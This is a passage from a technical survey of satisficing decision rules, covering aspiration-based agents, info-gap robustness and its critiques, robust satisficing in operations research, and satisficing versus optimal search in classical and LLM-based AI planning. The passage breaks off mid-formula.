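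Dima and colleagues also distinguish their agent from a quantilizer, which they describe as assigning some probability to every feasible expected total above a threshold. With one criterion, their algorithm can imitate this by stretching the target to fit each new state's range instead of shifting it, but that method doesn't work with several criteria. More importantly, a quantilizer limits every hidden cost relative to the base distribution but guarantees no particular total, while the aspiration-based agent guarantees the expected totals of its listed metrics but nothing about unlisted costs.

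### The optimization that remains

The algorithm involves a lot of maximization, even though the agent doesn't maximize any total. With one criterion, the reference policies are the ones that maximize and minimize the total, so an agent that wants 10 to 12 parts still has to work out that commandeering every supplier would yield the most parts. Linear programs then maximize the size of each shifted target and the probability of the free choice.

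SatisfIA's introduction, *Aspiration-based designs*, allows some of this optimization. It forbids an agent to aim at the maximum of any function of the world's state or history, but permits optimizing functions of the agent's own policy, such as its randomness. It reserves the word "maximizer" for an agent that runs an optimization algorithm on an objective and then takes the action the algorithm returns. The linear programs are clearly permitted. The reference policies maximize a function of the world's history, but the agent uses them mainly to measure what is feasible.

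The agent can also end up following the reference policies it measures with. *Aspiration-based designs 2* notes that when a single-valued target lies outside an action's range and the agent takes that action anyway, it behaves like a maximizer or a minimizer from then on. For the shopping agent this just means buying one pack, but in other tasks it could mean pursuing the most extreme plan available. The suggested remedy is to use more moderate reference policies. If B and C were the reference policies in the parts problem, the agent would never use E as a counteracting option, although it could still pick E freely.

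Maximizing also makes the agent more sensitive to errors in its model. A search for the policy with the highest estimated total tends to find one whose total the model overestimates, and the agent then sets its later targets relative to that overestimate. Even with a perfect model, the rule doesn't stop the agent from getting someone else to maximize. *Aspiration-based designs* mentions a ban on causing other agents to maximize, but leaves it outside the project's scope.

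According to the same introduction, the decision algorithm must also be hard-coded and separate from the world model, so the agent cannot be a single trained network. *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, an earlier internship project under Heitzig, tried to train agents to achieve a set expected gain. It had promising results on bandit problems but ran into limits beyond them, and the project moved to planning with a known model. Dima and colleagues later reported preliminary experiments suggesting that an agent with one criterion could learn its reference policies.

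### From target ranges to human power

Heitzig's more recent work gives the agent an objective again. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an agent that tries to increase the power of the people around it, where power means being able to attain many different goals. Someone who can attain any one of $k$ goals for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits of power, and goals they can attain only with luck count for less. The agent doesn't need to know what anyone wants. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives much of the metric's form from axioms, including one under which moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the total.

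The agent maximizes this metric only softly. In the 2026 version, if an action is certain to lead to a state with long-term human power $L$, its probability is proportional to $2^{\beta L}$. The 2025 paper keeps $\beta$ finite to avoid the risks of over-optimization. If $\beta$ is 5, one extra bit of power makes an action $2^\beta = 32$ times as likely, and ten extra bits make it about $10^{15}$ times as likely. Like the tilted distributions used for language models, this rule sets no fixed limit on how much more likely an extreme option can become, so an action can receive most of the probability because the metric overrates it.

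## Choosing the option that stays acceptable under the largest error

The aspiration-based agent is guaranteed to achieve its totals only if its model is correct. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory for agents that expect their models to be wrong. Such an agent decides what performance it needs, then picks the option that can tolerate the largest error in its estimates and still deliver that performance.

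### The robustness function

The agent starts with a best estimate $\tilde u$ of some uncertain quantity $u$. Around the estimate is a family of sets $U(\alpha)$, which contain the values the agent treats as possible at a horizon of uncertainty $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$ the set contains only the estimate, and each larger set contains all the smaller ones. The agent assigns no probabilities to the values and sets no upper limit on $\alpha$. If $R(a,u)$ is the performance of option $a$ and $r_c$ is the required level, the option's robustness is

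$$\hat\alpha(a,r_c) = \max\left\{\alpha \geq 0 :\ \min_{u\in U(\alpha)} R(a,u) \geq r_c\right\}$$

The inner minimum is the worst performance within the horizon, and the outer maximum is the largest horizon at which that worst performance is still good enough.

In the parts problem, suppose the agent may have overestimated every mean by up to a fraction $\alpha$. An option with an estimated mean of $M$ then averages at least $(1-\alpha)M$ parts, which is enough as long as $\alpha$ is at most $1 - 10/M$.

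| Option | Estimated mean | Robustness for a requirement of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A, standard order | 11.4 | 0.12 |
| B, small order | 9 | fails even at α = 0 |
| C, checked order | 11.76 | 0.15 |
| D, long shot | 20 | 0.50 |
| E, commandeering every supplier | 499.5 | 0.98 |

The agent satisfices on the number of parts but maximizes its margin for error, so it picks E, whose huge surplus of parts gives it the largest margin. When the same fractional error applies to every option, robustness rises with the estimated mean, so the agent makes the same choice as a plain maximizer whenever at least one option meets the requirement. D comes second because the requirement applies only to the mean.

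Ben-Haim (2011), in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, derives that, in general, robustness never increases when the requirement goes up, and that an agent has no robustness if it requires exactly what its model predicts. For example, requiring 499.5 parts from E leaves no room for error. He concludes that satisficing is more robust than optimizing. But this conclusion compares a low requirement with a high one, and doesn't imply that the option with the best estimate is fragile. E has both the highest estimate and the largest margin above 10.

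A designer can get a moderate choice by satisficing on robustness too. If a margin of 0.1 is enough, A, C, D and E all pass, and an agent that then minimizes side effects chooses A. The designer can instead add a limit of 5 on the side-effect score and assume the agent may underestimate that score by the same fraction $\alpha$. E then fails even with no error, D has no margin, and the agent chooses C because its margin of 0.15 is larger than A's 0.12.

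### Preference reversals and windfalls

Which option is most robust can depend on the requirement when an error affects some options more than others. Suppose the agent has a fixed budget and must choose between two suppliers. If steel costs $z$ dollars more than forecast, an established supplier delivers $12 - z$ parts and a new one delivers $20 - 8z$, or nothing if the formula gives a negative number. Each supplier's robustness is the largest $z$ at which it still delivers the required number of parts.

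| Parts required | Established supplier | New supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $4.00 | $1.50 |
| 10 | $2.00 | $1.25 |
| 11 | $1.00 | $1.13 |
| 13 | fails | $0.88 |

An agent that needs 10 parts picks the established supplier, and one that needs 11 picks the new one. The switch comes at about 10.86 parts. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, calls this kind of choice an innovation dilemma, where the new technology looks better but is much less certain. He argues that the right choice depends on how much you need.

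Errors can also be favourable. The opportuneness function gives the smallest error that would make a windfall of $r_w$ possible:

$$\hat\beta(a,r_w) = \min\left\{\alpha \geq 0 :\ \max_{u\in U(\alpha)} R(a,u) \geq r_w\right\}$$

A smaller opportuneness value is better. A windfall of 24 parts requires steel to be 12 dollars cheaper than forecast with the established supplier, but only 50 cents cheaper with the new one. Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness to break ties between equally robust options, or giving up a little robustness when this makes a windfall much easier to reach. Either use would again reward an agent that needs only 10 parts for getting more than 10.

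### The normative case

Simon's agent satisfices because it can't compute the best option. In *What Makes a Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010) argue that even an agent with unlimited computing power should often satisfice, because it can't know the probabilities that maximizing requires.

Schwartz and colleagues' main example is a student choosing a college. They recommend choosing the college that would remain satisfactory under the widest range of errors. The standard advice is to list everything that matters, weight each item, score each college and add up the results. But the scores are guesses, the student's interests may change, and some influences, such as a roommate or the departure of a favourite professor, can't be predicted at all. Assigning probabilities to these may only disguise ignorance. Similarly, someone saving for retirement could look for the investment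 strategy that yields a million dollars under the widest range of conditions, instead of the one with the highest expected return.

They deny that this implicitly relies on probabilities. If Brown has three field biologists and Swarthmore has one, Brown can lose more of them before the student has none left to work with, and we can see this without estimating how likely anyone is to leave. But counting departures still requires a judgment about which errors are comparable. If Brown's three biologists share a laboratory, its closure could remove all three at once.

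A critic could also add robustness to the utility function and call the whole procedure maximizing. Schwartz and colleagues reply that the new utility function relies on estimates too, so the agent should satisfice on that function and maximize robustness to errors in it. They think this avoids an infinite regress as long as the agent is willing to judge what it does and doesn't know.

In general, the rule is not equivalent to maximizing the expected value of a transformed objective. Daniel Ellsberg's urns, which Schwartz and colleagues use to introduce ambiguity, provide a counterexample. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. The agent wins a prize if it draws the colour it names, and its best estimate of the chance of winning is 0.5 for either urn. If it requires a chance of at least 0.4, the known urn always meets the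 requirement, while the unknown urn falls short if the estimate is more than 0.1 too high. The agent therefore prefers the known urn whichever colour it names. An expected-utility maximizer with that preference would have to believe that red and black each have a chance below one half in the unknown urn, which is impossible because the two chances must sum to one.

### Is it a form of maximin?

Ben-Haim has described info-gap theory as radically different from all other theories of decision under uncertainty. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich disputes this in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007), where he proves that the info-gap model is an instance of Abraham Wald's maximin, the worst-case rule introduced earlier as max-min.

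The proof lets the agent choose an option and a horizon together. The pair scores $\alpha$ if the requirement holds for every value in $U(\alpha)$, and 0 if it fails for any of them. An imaginary opponent then picks the worst value in the set. The agent's best guaranteed score is

$$\max_{a,\,\alpha}\ \min_{u\in U(\alpha)}\ \alpha\cdot \mathbf{1}[R(a,u)\geq r_c] \;=\; \max_a\ \hat\alpha(a,r_c)$$

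where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For a fixed option, the score grows with $\alpha$ until the requirement first fails somewhere in the set, then drops to 0. Its peak is the option's robustness.

Ben-Haim accepts that a modeller can describe either rule's choice as the other's by picking a suitable error bound or performance requirement. But he replies that the rules still differ for the person deciding, who needs to know a bound on the error to use maximin and a required performance to use info-gap. The rules can disagree even if both agents expect the same errors. Suppose both agents think steel could cost up to 1 dollar more than forecast, and both need 10 parts. In the worst case, the established supplier delivers 11 parts and the new one delivers 12, so a maximin agent picks the new supplier. The info-gap agent picks the established one because it can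 still deliver 10 parts if steel rises by 2 dollars, while the new one can do so only up to a rise of 1.25 dollars.

The theorem and the reply are compatible because the info-gap agent follows maximin with the horizon as its payoff, while the ordinary maximin agent uses the number of parts. In the steel example, both suppliers meet the requirement if the 1-dollar bound is right, so the info-gap choice has an advantage only if the bound might be wrong.

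### Searching around one estimate

Sniedovich's other, more serious criticism is that an option's robustness depends only on values up to the first failure, so it stays the same however large the full range of possible values is. The established supplier has a robustness of 2 dollars whether steel could rise by 5 dollars or by 5,000. If uncertainty is severe, the estimate is probably poor, and a search around a poor estimate may never come near the true value.

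He illustrates this with an investor who splits a budget between two securities and needs a return of 10 per unit invested. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, and the uncertainty sets are circles centered on (16, 14), the most robust portfolio puts 60% in the first security and tolerates an error of about 7.2. As the estimate moves from (10, 20) to (20, 10), the first security's share rises from 0% to 100%. The theory doesn't specify which of these estimates to start from.

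The rule can also misrank options when one of them fails at some errors but is acceptable again at larger ones. Schwartz and colleagues describe the rule as finding the option that is good enough under the widest range of future states, but Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009) contains a counterexample. To illustrate with numbers, suppose one order fails only if a temperature forecast is wrong by between 2 and 3 degrees, and another fails whenever the forecast is wrong by more than 2.5 degrees. The first order is acceptable for almost all errors, but the rule prefers the second because its robustness is 2.5 and the first's is 2.

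In *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, Sniedovich equates the robustness function with the radius of stability, an established measure of how far a system can move from a given point before it fails. *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012) objects to using that measure to handle severe uncertainty.

Ben-Haim replied in *Risk Analysis* that using a model doesn't make the theory local. The larger an option's robustness, the wider the region around the estimate over which the agent can be confident, and the analyst has to judge whether that region is wide enough. This reply works when the robustness clearly exceeds any plausible error. But to judge that 2 dollars is a lot, the analyst needs some idea of how much steel prices move, which is part of the information the theory was meant to do without. The reply also doesn't address the misranking of patchy failures.

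### When robustness matches the chance of success

Ben-Haim's strongest argument is that the most robust option is sometimes also the one most likely to succeed, even when the agent doesn't know the probabilities. In the steel example, the established supplier meets a requirement of 10 if the price rise is at most 2 dollars, and the new supplier meets it if the rise is at most 1.25. The established supplier meets the requirement whenever the new one does, so it is at least as likely to succeed under every possible distribution of prices.

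His main theorem covers problems with one uncertain number, where performance never improves as that number moves in the harmful direction. Under some technical conditions, robustness ranks two options in the same order as their probability of success if and only if the uncertainty sets and the true probabilities are "coherent". Roughly, the sets must reflect how the probabilities differ between options. If neither the sets nor the probabilities depend on the option, as in the steel example, they are automatically coherent. Some problems with several uncertain numbers can be reduced to one. For example, an investor with many risky assets may care only about their total payoff.

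Coherence can fail when each option has its own source of error. Suppose the two suppliers' deliveries vary for separate reasons, and the uncertainty sets treat the new supplier's errors as eight times as large as the other's. If the errors are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 8 parts for the new supplier and 1 for the other, their chances of delivering at least 10 parts are 89.4% and 97.7%. This ranking matches their robustness values of 1.25 and 2, which are also Roy's safety-first ratios. But if the new supplier's standard deviation is actually 4, its chance is 99.4%, so the supplier with the higher robustness is less likely to deliver enough parts.

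The agent would need to know something about the probabilities to check for coherence. Ben-Haim suggests that competition could replace this check, because agents whose sets happen to be coherent survive more often. That could explain how an animal that forages every day comes to choose well, but it is less helpful for a decision that nobody has faced before, where severe uncertainty is most likely.

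In the parts problem, if the same unknown fraction applies to every mean, the conditions hold and E is the option most likely to have a true mean of at least 10.

### Limiting how far a plan misses its target

Robustness depends on how large the error must be before an option fails, but not on how badly it fails beyond that point. *Robust Satisficing* (Long, Sim and Zhou, 2022) develops a version for operations research that also limits the size of the failure.

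They were responding to the optimizer's curse, in which the option that looks best in the data tends to do worse in practice than the data suggest. Suppose two plans both cost 10 on average, and the estimate for each is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates is 9 three times in four and 11 otherwise, so it averages 9.5. Choosing the plan with the lower estimate therefore understates its cost by 0.5 on average, even though each estimate is unbiased. The problem is worst when there is little data, and a company that plans weekly gets at most 52 observations a year.

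Robust optimization handles this by minimizing the worst expected cost over all distributions within a distance $r$ of the observed one. But $r$ is hard to choose. If it is too small, the set may not contain the true distribution, and if it is too large, the plan is too cautious. Long and colleagues ask the user for a target cost $\tau$ instead, such as 5% above the lowest cost the data appear to allow, and solve

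$$\min_{x,\,k\geq 0}\ k \quad\text{subject to}\quad E_P[f(x,z)] - \tau \;\leq\; k\,\Delta(P,\hat P)\quad\text{for every distribution } P$$

Here $f(x,z)$ is the cost of plan $x$ when the uncertain quantity is $z$, $\hat P$ is the observed distribution, and $\Delta$ measures how far another distribution is from $\hat P$. The plan has to meet the target if $\hat P$ is correct. If $\hat P$ is wrong, the average cost may exceed the target by at most $k$ times $\Delta$. The agent picks the plan with the smallest $k$, which Long and colleagues call its fragility.

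This can reverse the info-gap choice. Suppose the agent needs 11 parts, its only forecast is that the price of steel won't change, and distance is the average size of the price error. The new supplier's shortfall is largest relative to the price error when steel is 2.50 dollars above forecast. It then delivers nothing, leaving the agent 11 parts short, so $k = 11/2.5 = 4.4$. The established supplier delivers nothing only when steel is 12 dollars above forecast, so its $k$ is $11/12$, or 0.92. Info-gap picks the new supplier because it tolerates a slightly larger price error before falling short, 1.13 dollars instead of 1. The newer rule picks the established supplier because its shortfall grows much more slowly as the price error increases.

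The result depends on the distance measure. *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model* (2024) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite for any distribution that includes an outcome not in the data. With a single forecast, every other steel price would be infinitely far away, so both suppliers would look perfectly robust. Long and colleagues mainly use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, so it also covers unobserved prices.

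Limiting the size of a failure doesn't rule out E. If distance is the fraction by which the agent has overestimated the means, A, C, D and E all have a $k$ of 10, because each delivers nothing at a fraction of 1. If the fraction can't exceed 0.9, E still averages about 50 parts in the worst case, so its $k$ is 0 and the agent picks it.

The method outperformed the alternatives in tests by its developers. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (Long and colleagues, 2021) reports numerical studies in which its solutions dominated those from robust optimization. *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing* (Sim, Tang and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to investing in wine and pricing several products. The method earned more on average, at lower risk, than making a prediction and then optimizing as if it were correct, and the improvement was notable when data were scarce. *Statistical Properties of Robust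 Satisficing* (2024) attributes the method's advantage over robust optimization to avoiding worst cases drawn from an unnecessarily large set.

### Satisficing measures

Long and colleagues' fragility score belongs to a family of scores that Brown and Sim (2009) introduced for finance in *Satisficing Measures for Analysis of Risky Positions*. A satisficing measure rates an investment by how well it can reach a target. Brown and Sim argue that investors find it more natural to specify a target than a risk tolerance.

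Ranking options by their probability of reaching a target can penalize diversification. Suppose two independent bonds each pay 120 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, and the investor needs 100. Splitting the money between them lowers the chance of reaching 100 from 0.9 to 0.81, although it also cuts the chance of losing everything from 0.1 to 0.01. Brown and Sim propose a class of measures that reward diversification.

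Each satisficing measure corresponds to a family of risk measures, ordered from lenient to strict. An investment's score is the strictest measure under which it still meets the target. One family uses conditional value-at-risk, which is the average over the worst fraction $p$ of cases and is stricter when $p$ is smaller. For A, the worst fraction $p$ includes the 5% of cases with no parts, so the average is $12(p-0.05)/p$ parts, which reaches 10 when $p$ is 0.3.

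The score, which is the average over the worst fraction $p$ of outcomes, is also the lowest mean possible if the true probability of each outcome can be up to $1/p$ times the agent's estimate. So A still averages 10 parts if failure is 3.3 times as likely as the agent thinks.

| Option | Smallest worst fraction that averages 10 parts | Largest tolerated factor of error |
|---|---|---|
| A, standard order | 0.30 | 3.3 |
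| B, small order | none | fails |
| C, checked order | 0.12 | 8.3 |
| D, long shot | 0.995 | 1.005 |
| E, commandeering every supplier | 0.001 | 980 |

D ranked second under info-gap but now ranks last among the options that pass, because a slight error in its tiny chance of success can bring its mean below 10. E is still first by a wide margin.

### Finding a robust design by trial

The rules so far start from an estimate, but an agent may have to learn how its options perform. *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (2023) adapts Long and colleagues' model to an agent that learns an unknown function from noisy trials while conditions vary. The agent has a reference distribution for those conditions but doesn't know how far that distribution is from the true one, so it looks for a choice whose shortfall grows slowly as the two diverge.

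Kinnunen, Mikkola and colleagues (2026), in *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization*, consider designs that the agent can test under controlled conditions but that other people will carry out less precisely. One of their examples is a cake recipe, which professionals develop with exact measurements and home bakers then follow with imprecise spoons and ovens. A design $x$ is acceptable if its quality $f(x)$ is at least $t$. The agent looks for the one with the largest radius $\rho$ within which every altered version is still acceptable:

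$$\rho(x) = \sup\left\{r > 0 :\ \inf_{\|\delta\| < r} f(x+\delta) \geq t\right\}$$

This is the info-gap robustness function again, with the intended design as the estimate. Here it can lead the agent away from an extreme choice. In a two-dimensional test, the highest peak, at (0.95, 0.95), was narrow, and the most robust design was on a wider hill at (0.51, 0.51). In the parts problem, a high score doesn't conflict with robustness, because E's surplus protects it against almost any error.

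The edge of the acceptable region determines the radius, so the algorithm mostly tests designs near that edge and often never tests the one it finally recommends. Kinnunen and colleagues compared it with an ordinary maximizer and two earlier robust methods on five tasks, measuring how far the radius of each recommended design fell short of the best possible. In a robot-pushing task with a low threshold, the average gap was 0.13 for their algorithm, 0.32 for the maximizer, and 0.14 and 0.27 for the robust methods. With a high threshold, one of the robust methods did slightly better than their algorithm, at 0.11 against 0.13. Both robust methods had the advantage of being given the best possible radius, which a designer wouldn't normally know.

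The new algorithm loses its advantage as the threshold approaches the highest attainable quality. In a six-dimensional test with a maximum of about 3.3, when the threshold was near this maximum, all the acceptable designs lay close to the peak, and the ordinary maximizer found a good one faster.

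## Satisficing and optimal planning in classical AI

Most of the earlier rules choose from a list of options, but a planner must build its options from individual actions, and there are usually far too many combinations to examine them all. Researchers in AI planning call a planner satisficing if it may return any plan that reaches the goal, however long or inefficient. The goal takes the place of the aspiration level, and accepting any plan that reaches it is meant to reduce search.

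### The best order for an all-or-none search

In 1975 Simon and the statistician Joseph Kadane worked out how to search when any solution will do. Their example was a treasure hunt, which *Optimal Satisficing Tree Searches* (Geiger and Barnett, 1991) uses to explain the theory. Treasure chests are buried at some of several sites. For each layer of earth, the digger knows the cost of removing it and the probability that a chest lies just beneath. The digger stops at the first chest and wants the digging order with the lowest expected cost.

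Suppose the digger can remove layers in any order. Starting with layer 1 costs $c_1$, and the digger pays for layer 2 only if layer 1 hides nothing, which has probability $1-p_1$. Starting with layer 1 is therefore better than starting with layer 2 if

$$c_1 + (1-p_1)\,c_2 \;<\; c_2 + (1-p_2)\,c_1, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \frac{p_1}{c_1} > \frac{p_2}{c_2}$$

The same comparison holds for any two neighbours in a longer sequence, so the best order runs from the highest ratio of probability to cost to the lowest. Barnett and Cohen (1983), in *A Wrinkle on Satisficing Search Problems*, point out that if the attempts are independent, the order affects the expected cost but not the chance of success. The ratio rule fails if the searcher incurs a cost to undo each failed attempt before making another, but they give an efficient method for that case.

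A digger has to start at the top, so a layer that is unlikely to hold a chest can still be worth removing to reach the one below. Suppose every layer costs 1 to dig. At one site, the top layer has a 0.1 chance of hiding a chest and the layer below has a 0.8 chance. Another site has a single layer with a 0.3 chance. The two layers at the first site together have a 0.82 chance of success and an expected cost of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Their ratio of chance to cost is 0.43, which is higher than the single layer's 0.3, even though the top layer's ratio alone is only 0.1. Starting at the first site costs 2.08 on average, compared with 2.33 for starting with the single layer.

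*Optimal Strategies for a Class of Constrained Sequential Problems* (Kadane and Simon, 1977) extended the analysis to any constraints on which steps must come before others. Orponen and Greiner (1990) note that finding the best order is NP-hard in such general cases. A searcher who accepts any solution can therefore still face a hard optimization problem in deciding where to look.

The ratio also depends on what counts as a cost. Suppose the agent in the parts problem places orders one at a time until one delivers at least 10 parts, and the deliveries are independent. If each order takes a day and the agent minimizes days, it starts with E, commandeering every supplier, because E has the highest chance of success. If it minimizes the total side-effect score, it tries A, then C, and reaches E only once in a thousand searches.

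### Four planning problems

A classical planning problem consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. A state is a list of facts, such as where a robot is and what it is carrying. Each action has preconditions that must be true before the agent can take it, effects that make some facts true and others false, and a cost. Nothing is random, and the agent always knows the state. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one where the goal holds, and its cost is the sum of its actions' costs.

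Suppose a robot has to drive from a workshop to a store to collect parts. It can take the corridors in 10 minutes, cross a yard in 12, or use a ring road in 20. The minimum plan cost, $C^*$, is therefore 10 minutes. The robot might receive four kinds of request.

| Task | Requirement | Acceptable routes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing planning | reach the goal | all three |
| Optimal planning | cost equals $C^*$ | corridors |
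| Bounded-suboptimal planning, $w = 1.8$ | cost at most $wC^*$, here 18 minutes | corridors, yard |
| Bounded-cost planning | cost below 15 minutes | corridors, yard |

The factor $w$ sets a relative threshold, as ε-optimality does in bandit problems, so locking the corridors would raise the limit to 21.6 minutes and make the ring road acceptable. A fixed limit wouldn't change, but there may be no plan that meets it, and proving that can be as hard as optimal planning. To prove that the corridors are the fastest route, the robot has to rule out every plan that takes less than 10 minutes.

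### A*, greedy search and weighted A*

Planners usually search with a heuristic, a function $h(s)$ that estimates the remaining cost from state $s$. A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates this cost. For the robot, the time needed to drive straight to the store at top speed is an admissible heuristic, since no real route can be faster.

The standard algorithms keep a list of states they have reached but not yet expanded. Expanding a state means generating every state that one action can lead to from it. The algorithm repeatedly picks a state from the list and expands it, until the state it picks satisfies the goal. The algorithms differ in how they pick. If $g(s)$ is the cost of the cheapest path found so far to $s$, then:

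- A* picks the state with the lowest $g(s)+h(s)$, an estimate of the total cost of a plan through $s$.
- Greedy best-first search picks the state with the lowest $h(s)$ and ignores the cost already incurred.
- Weighted A* picks the state with the lowest $g(s)+w\,h(s)$, where $w$ is at least 1.

The next table shows the places on the robot's three routes.

| Place | Minutes to reach it, $g$ | Estimate, $h$ | $g+h$ | $g+2h$ |
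|---|---|---|---|---|
| First corridor | 2 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Second corridor | 4 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Third corridor | 7 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Yard | 9 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Ring road | 19 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

From the workshop, the robot can go to the first corridor, the yard or the ring road. Greedy search picks the ring road, which has the lowest estimate, and returns the 20-minute plan. Weighted A* with $w=2$ picks the yard, because its score of 15 is lower than the other two scores, 16 and 21, and returns the 12-minute plan. A* expands all three corridors and returns the 10-minute plan. Counting the workshop, A* expands four states, while the other two algorithms expand two each.

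Weighted A* guarantees a cost of at most $wC^*$ if the heuristic is admissible and the algorithm reconsiders a state whenever it finds a cheaper path there. To see why, take a cheapest plan and find the first state $s$ on it that the search hasn't yet expanded at its lowest possible cost. The search has expanded the state before $s$ at its lowest cost, so $s$ is on the list with the correct $g(s)$. If $h^*(s)$ is the true remaining cost, then

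$$g(s)+w\,h(s) \;\leq\; g(s)+w\,h^*(s) \;\leq\; w\,[g(s)+h^*(s)] \;=\; wC^*$$

When the algorithm picks a goal state, $h$ is 0 there, so the state's score is the cost $C$ of the plan. The algorithm picks the state with the lowest score on the list, so $C$ can't exceed the score of $s$, which is at most $wC^*$. With $w=1$, this is the proof that A* finds a cheapest plan.

The bound is often loose. With $w=2$ it allows a 20-minute plan, but the robot finds one that takes 12 minutes. On this map, weighted A* returns the route through the corridors when $w$ is below 1.75, the route through the yard when $w$ is between 1.75 and 5, and the ring road when $w$ is above 5.

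An admissible heuristic can also enforce a fixed limit. If the limit is 15 minutes, the search can discard the ring road immediately, because any plan through it takes at least 20 minutes. Greedy search then finds the 12-minute plan through the yard.

### Why a shortest plan can be much harder to find

In the blocks world, a standard test problem, an agent moves one block at a time to rearrange stacks on a table that has room for every block. Gupta and Nau (1991) proved in *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* that finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, even when the goal specifies the position of every block.

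When a blocks-world goal specifies every block's position, it is easy to find a plan at most twice as long as the shortest. Call a block misplaced if it, or any block below it, is not where the goal requires. The agent can put all the misplaced blocks on the table and then build the goal stacks from the bottom up, which moves each misplaced block at most twice and leaves the others alone. Any plan has to move each misplaced block at least once, because either its own position is wrong or a block below it has to move.

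*On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) traces the difficulty of finding a shortest plan to deadlocks. If A is on B, C is on D, and the agent has to swap A and C, neither can go straight to its new place because the other is in the way. The shortest plan takes three moves: put A on the table, move C onto B, then move A onto D. The simple method puts both A and C on the table first and takes four. In a large problem, putting one block on the table may break several deadlocks, and the hard part is finding the smallest set of blocks that breaks them all.

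Giving up the guarantee of an optimal plan saves a lot of work in some domains, but it does not ensure that a planner will find a plan quickly in every domain. Bylander (1994) proved that finding any plan at all is PSPACE-complete in general, and researchers believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

### LAMA and the satisficing competition

*The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) describes a satisficing planner that won its category of the 2008 International Planning Competition. LAMA alternates between two heuristics. One counts landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan. For example, a robot that has to deliver a box must first be holding it. The other heuristic is a version of FF, which solves an easier problem where actions never make a fact false and uses the cost of that solution as its estimate.

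LAMA starts with greedy search to get a plan quickly. It then runs weighted A* with smaller and smaller weights, restarting each time it finds a better plan, until it has searched everything or runs out of time. With the robot's map and estimates, this method would find the 20-minute plan, then the 12-minute plan with a weight of 3, and finally the 10-minute plan with a weight of 1. LAMA's own heuristics can overestimate, so the $wC^*$ guarantee doesn't apply to its plans.

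A planner that searches for a low-cost plan can fail to find any plan in time. Richter and Westphal found that in some domains a search that ignored costs solved far more problems. The LAMA planner therefore combines the estimated cost of reaching the goal with the estimated number of actions.

The competition encourages planners to keep improving their plans. Coles, Coles and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of the International Planning Competition*, define the satisficing track's task as finding the best plan possible, though not necessarily an optimal one. Taitler, Alford and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023 International Planning Competition*, give the score for each solved problem as

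$$\frac{C_{\text{ref}}}{C}$$

where $C$ is the cost of the planner's best plan and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is the cost of a reference plan, which the organizers made optimal for most problems. The ring road would score 0.5, the yard 0.83 and the corridors 1. A planner that stops at the first acceptable plan can therefore lose half the points. The separate agile track is closer to Simon's idea, because it scores only how quickly a planner finds a plan and ignores the plan's cost.

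Scorpion Maidu and Levitron won the satisficing track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, the latest edition with classical results, with 71.9 and 71.8 points. The organizers ran LAMA as a baseline, and its 68.8 points would have put it fourth. No planner beat LAMA in the agile track. The International Planning Competition (2026) again included a satisficing track, this time for problems with numerical quantities such as fuel.

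LAMA's strong results raised the question of whether planners had improved at all. In *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) ran 29 planners from past competitions on modern computers, with problems from 42 domains. FF, from 2000, solved 537 problems, the 2008 version of LAMA solved 644, the 2011 version solved 781, and Levitron solved 953. Every competition since 2008 produced a planner that solved more problems than any earlier planner.

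### Language models as planners

Early language models were poor planners. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested several generations of models on 360 new problems based on the 2023 competition's domains, some with hundreds of blocks. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the classical planners Scorpion Maidu (234) and LAMA (204). When random strings replaced all meaningful names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

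A language model can return a plan that doesn't work, so the researchers checked every plan with a separate program. The models also needed far more computation than the classical planners, which ran on a single processor core.

Another approach is to have a language model write the heuristic for an ordinary search. Any plan the search returns is valid, and a bad heuristic only makes the search slower or less likely to find one. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), the same three researchers asked models for 25 heuristics per domain and kept the one that solved the most training problems. With greedy search, DeepSeek R1's heuristics solved 373 of 720 test problems, while the FF heuristic solved 243 in the same planner. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) extends the approach to problems that existing planning languages can't express.

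These heuristics each work in only one domain. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite the code of general heuristics and kept the best versions. The strongest evolved heuristic solved 368 of 720 problems in unfamiliar domains, compared with 352 for the best of 19 existing heuristics. It evolved from a heuristic that gives no guidance into a variant of FF. It may overestimate, so A* isn't guaranteed to find an optimal plan with it.

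Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, removed this limitation by having a language model write both a heuristic and a proof that it is admissible, which the proof checker Lean then verifies. One of their heuristics is for a lift that can reach any floor in one move. If $W$ passengers are waiting, $R$ are on board, and the lift still has to visit $F$ other floors to collect or deliver them, the estimate is

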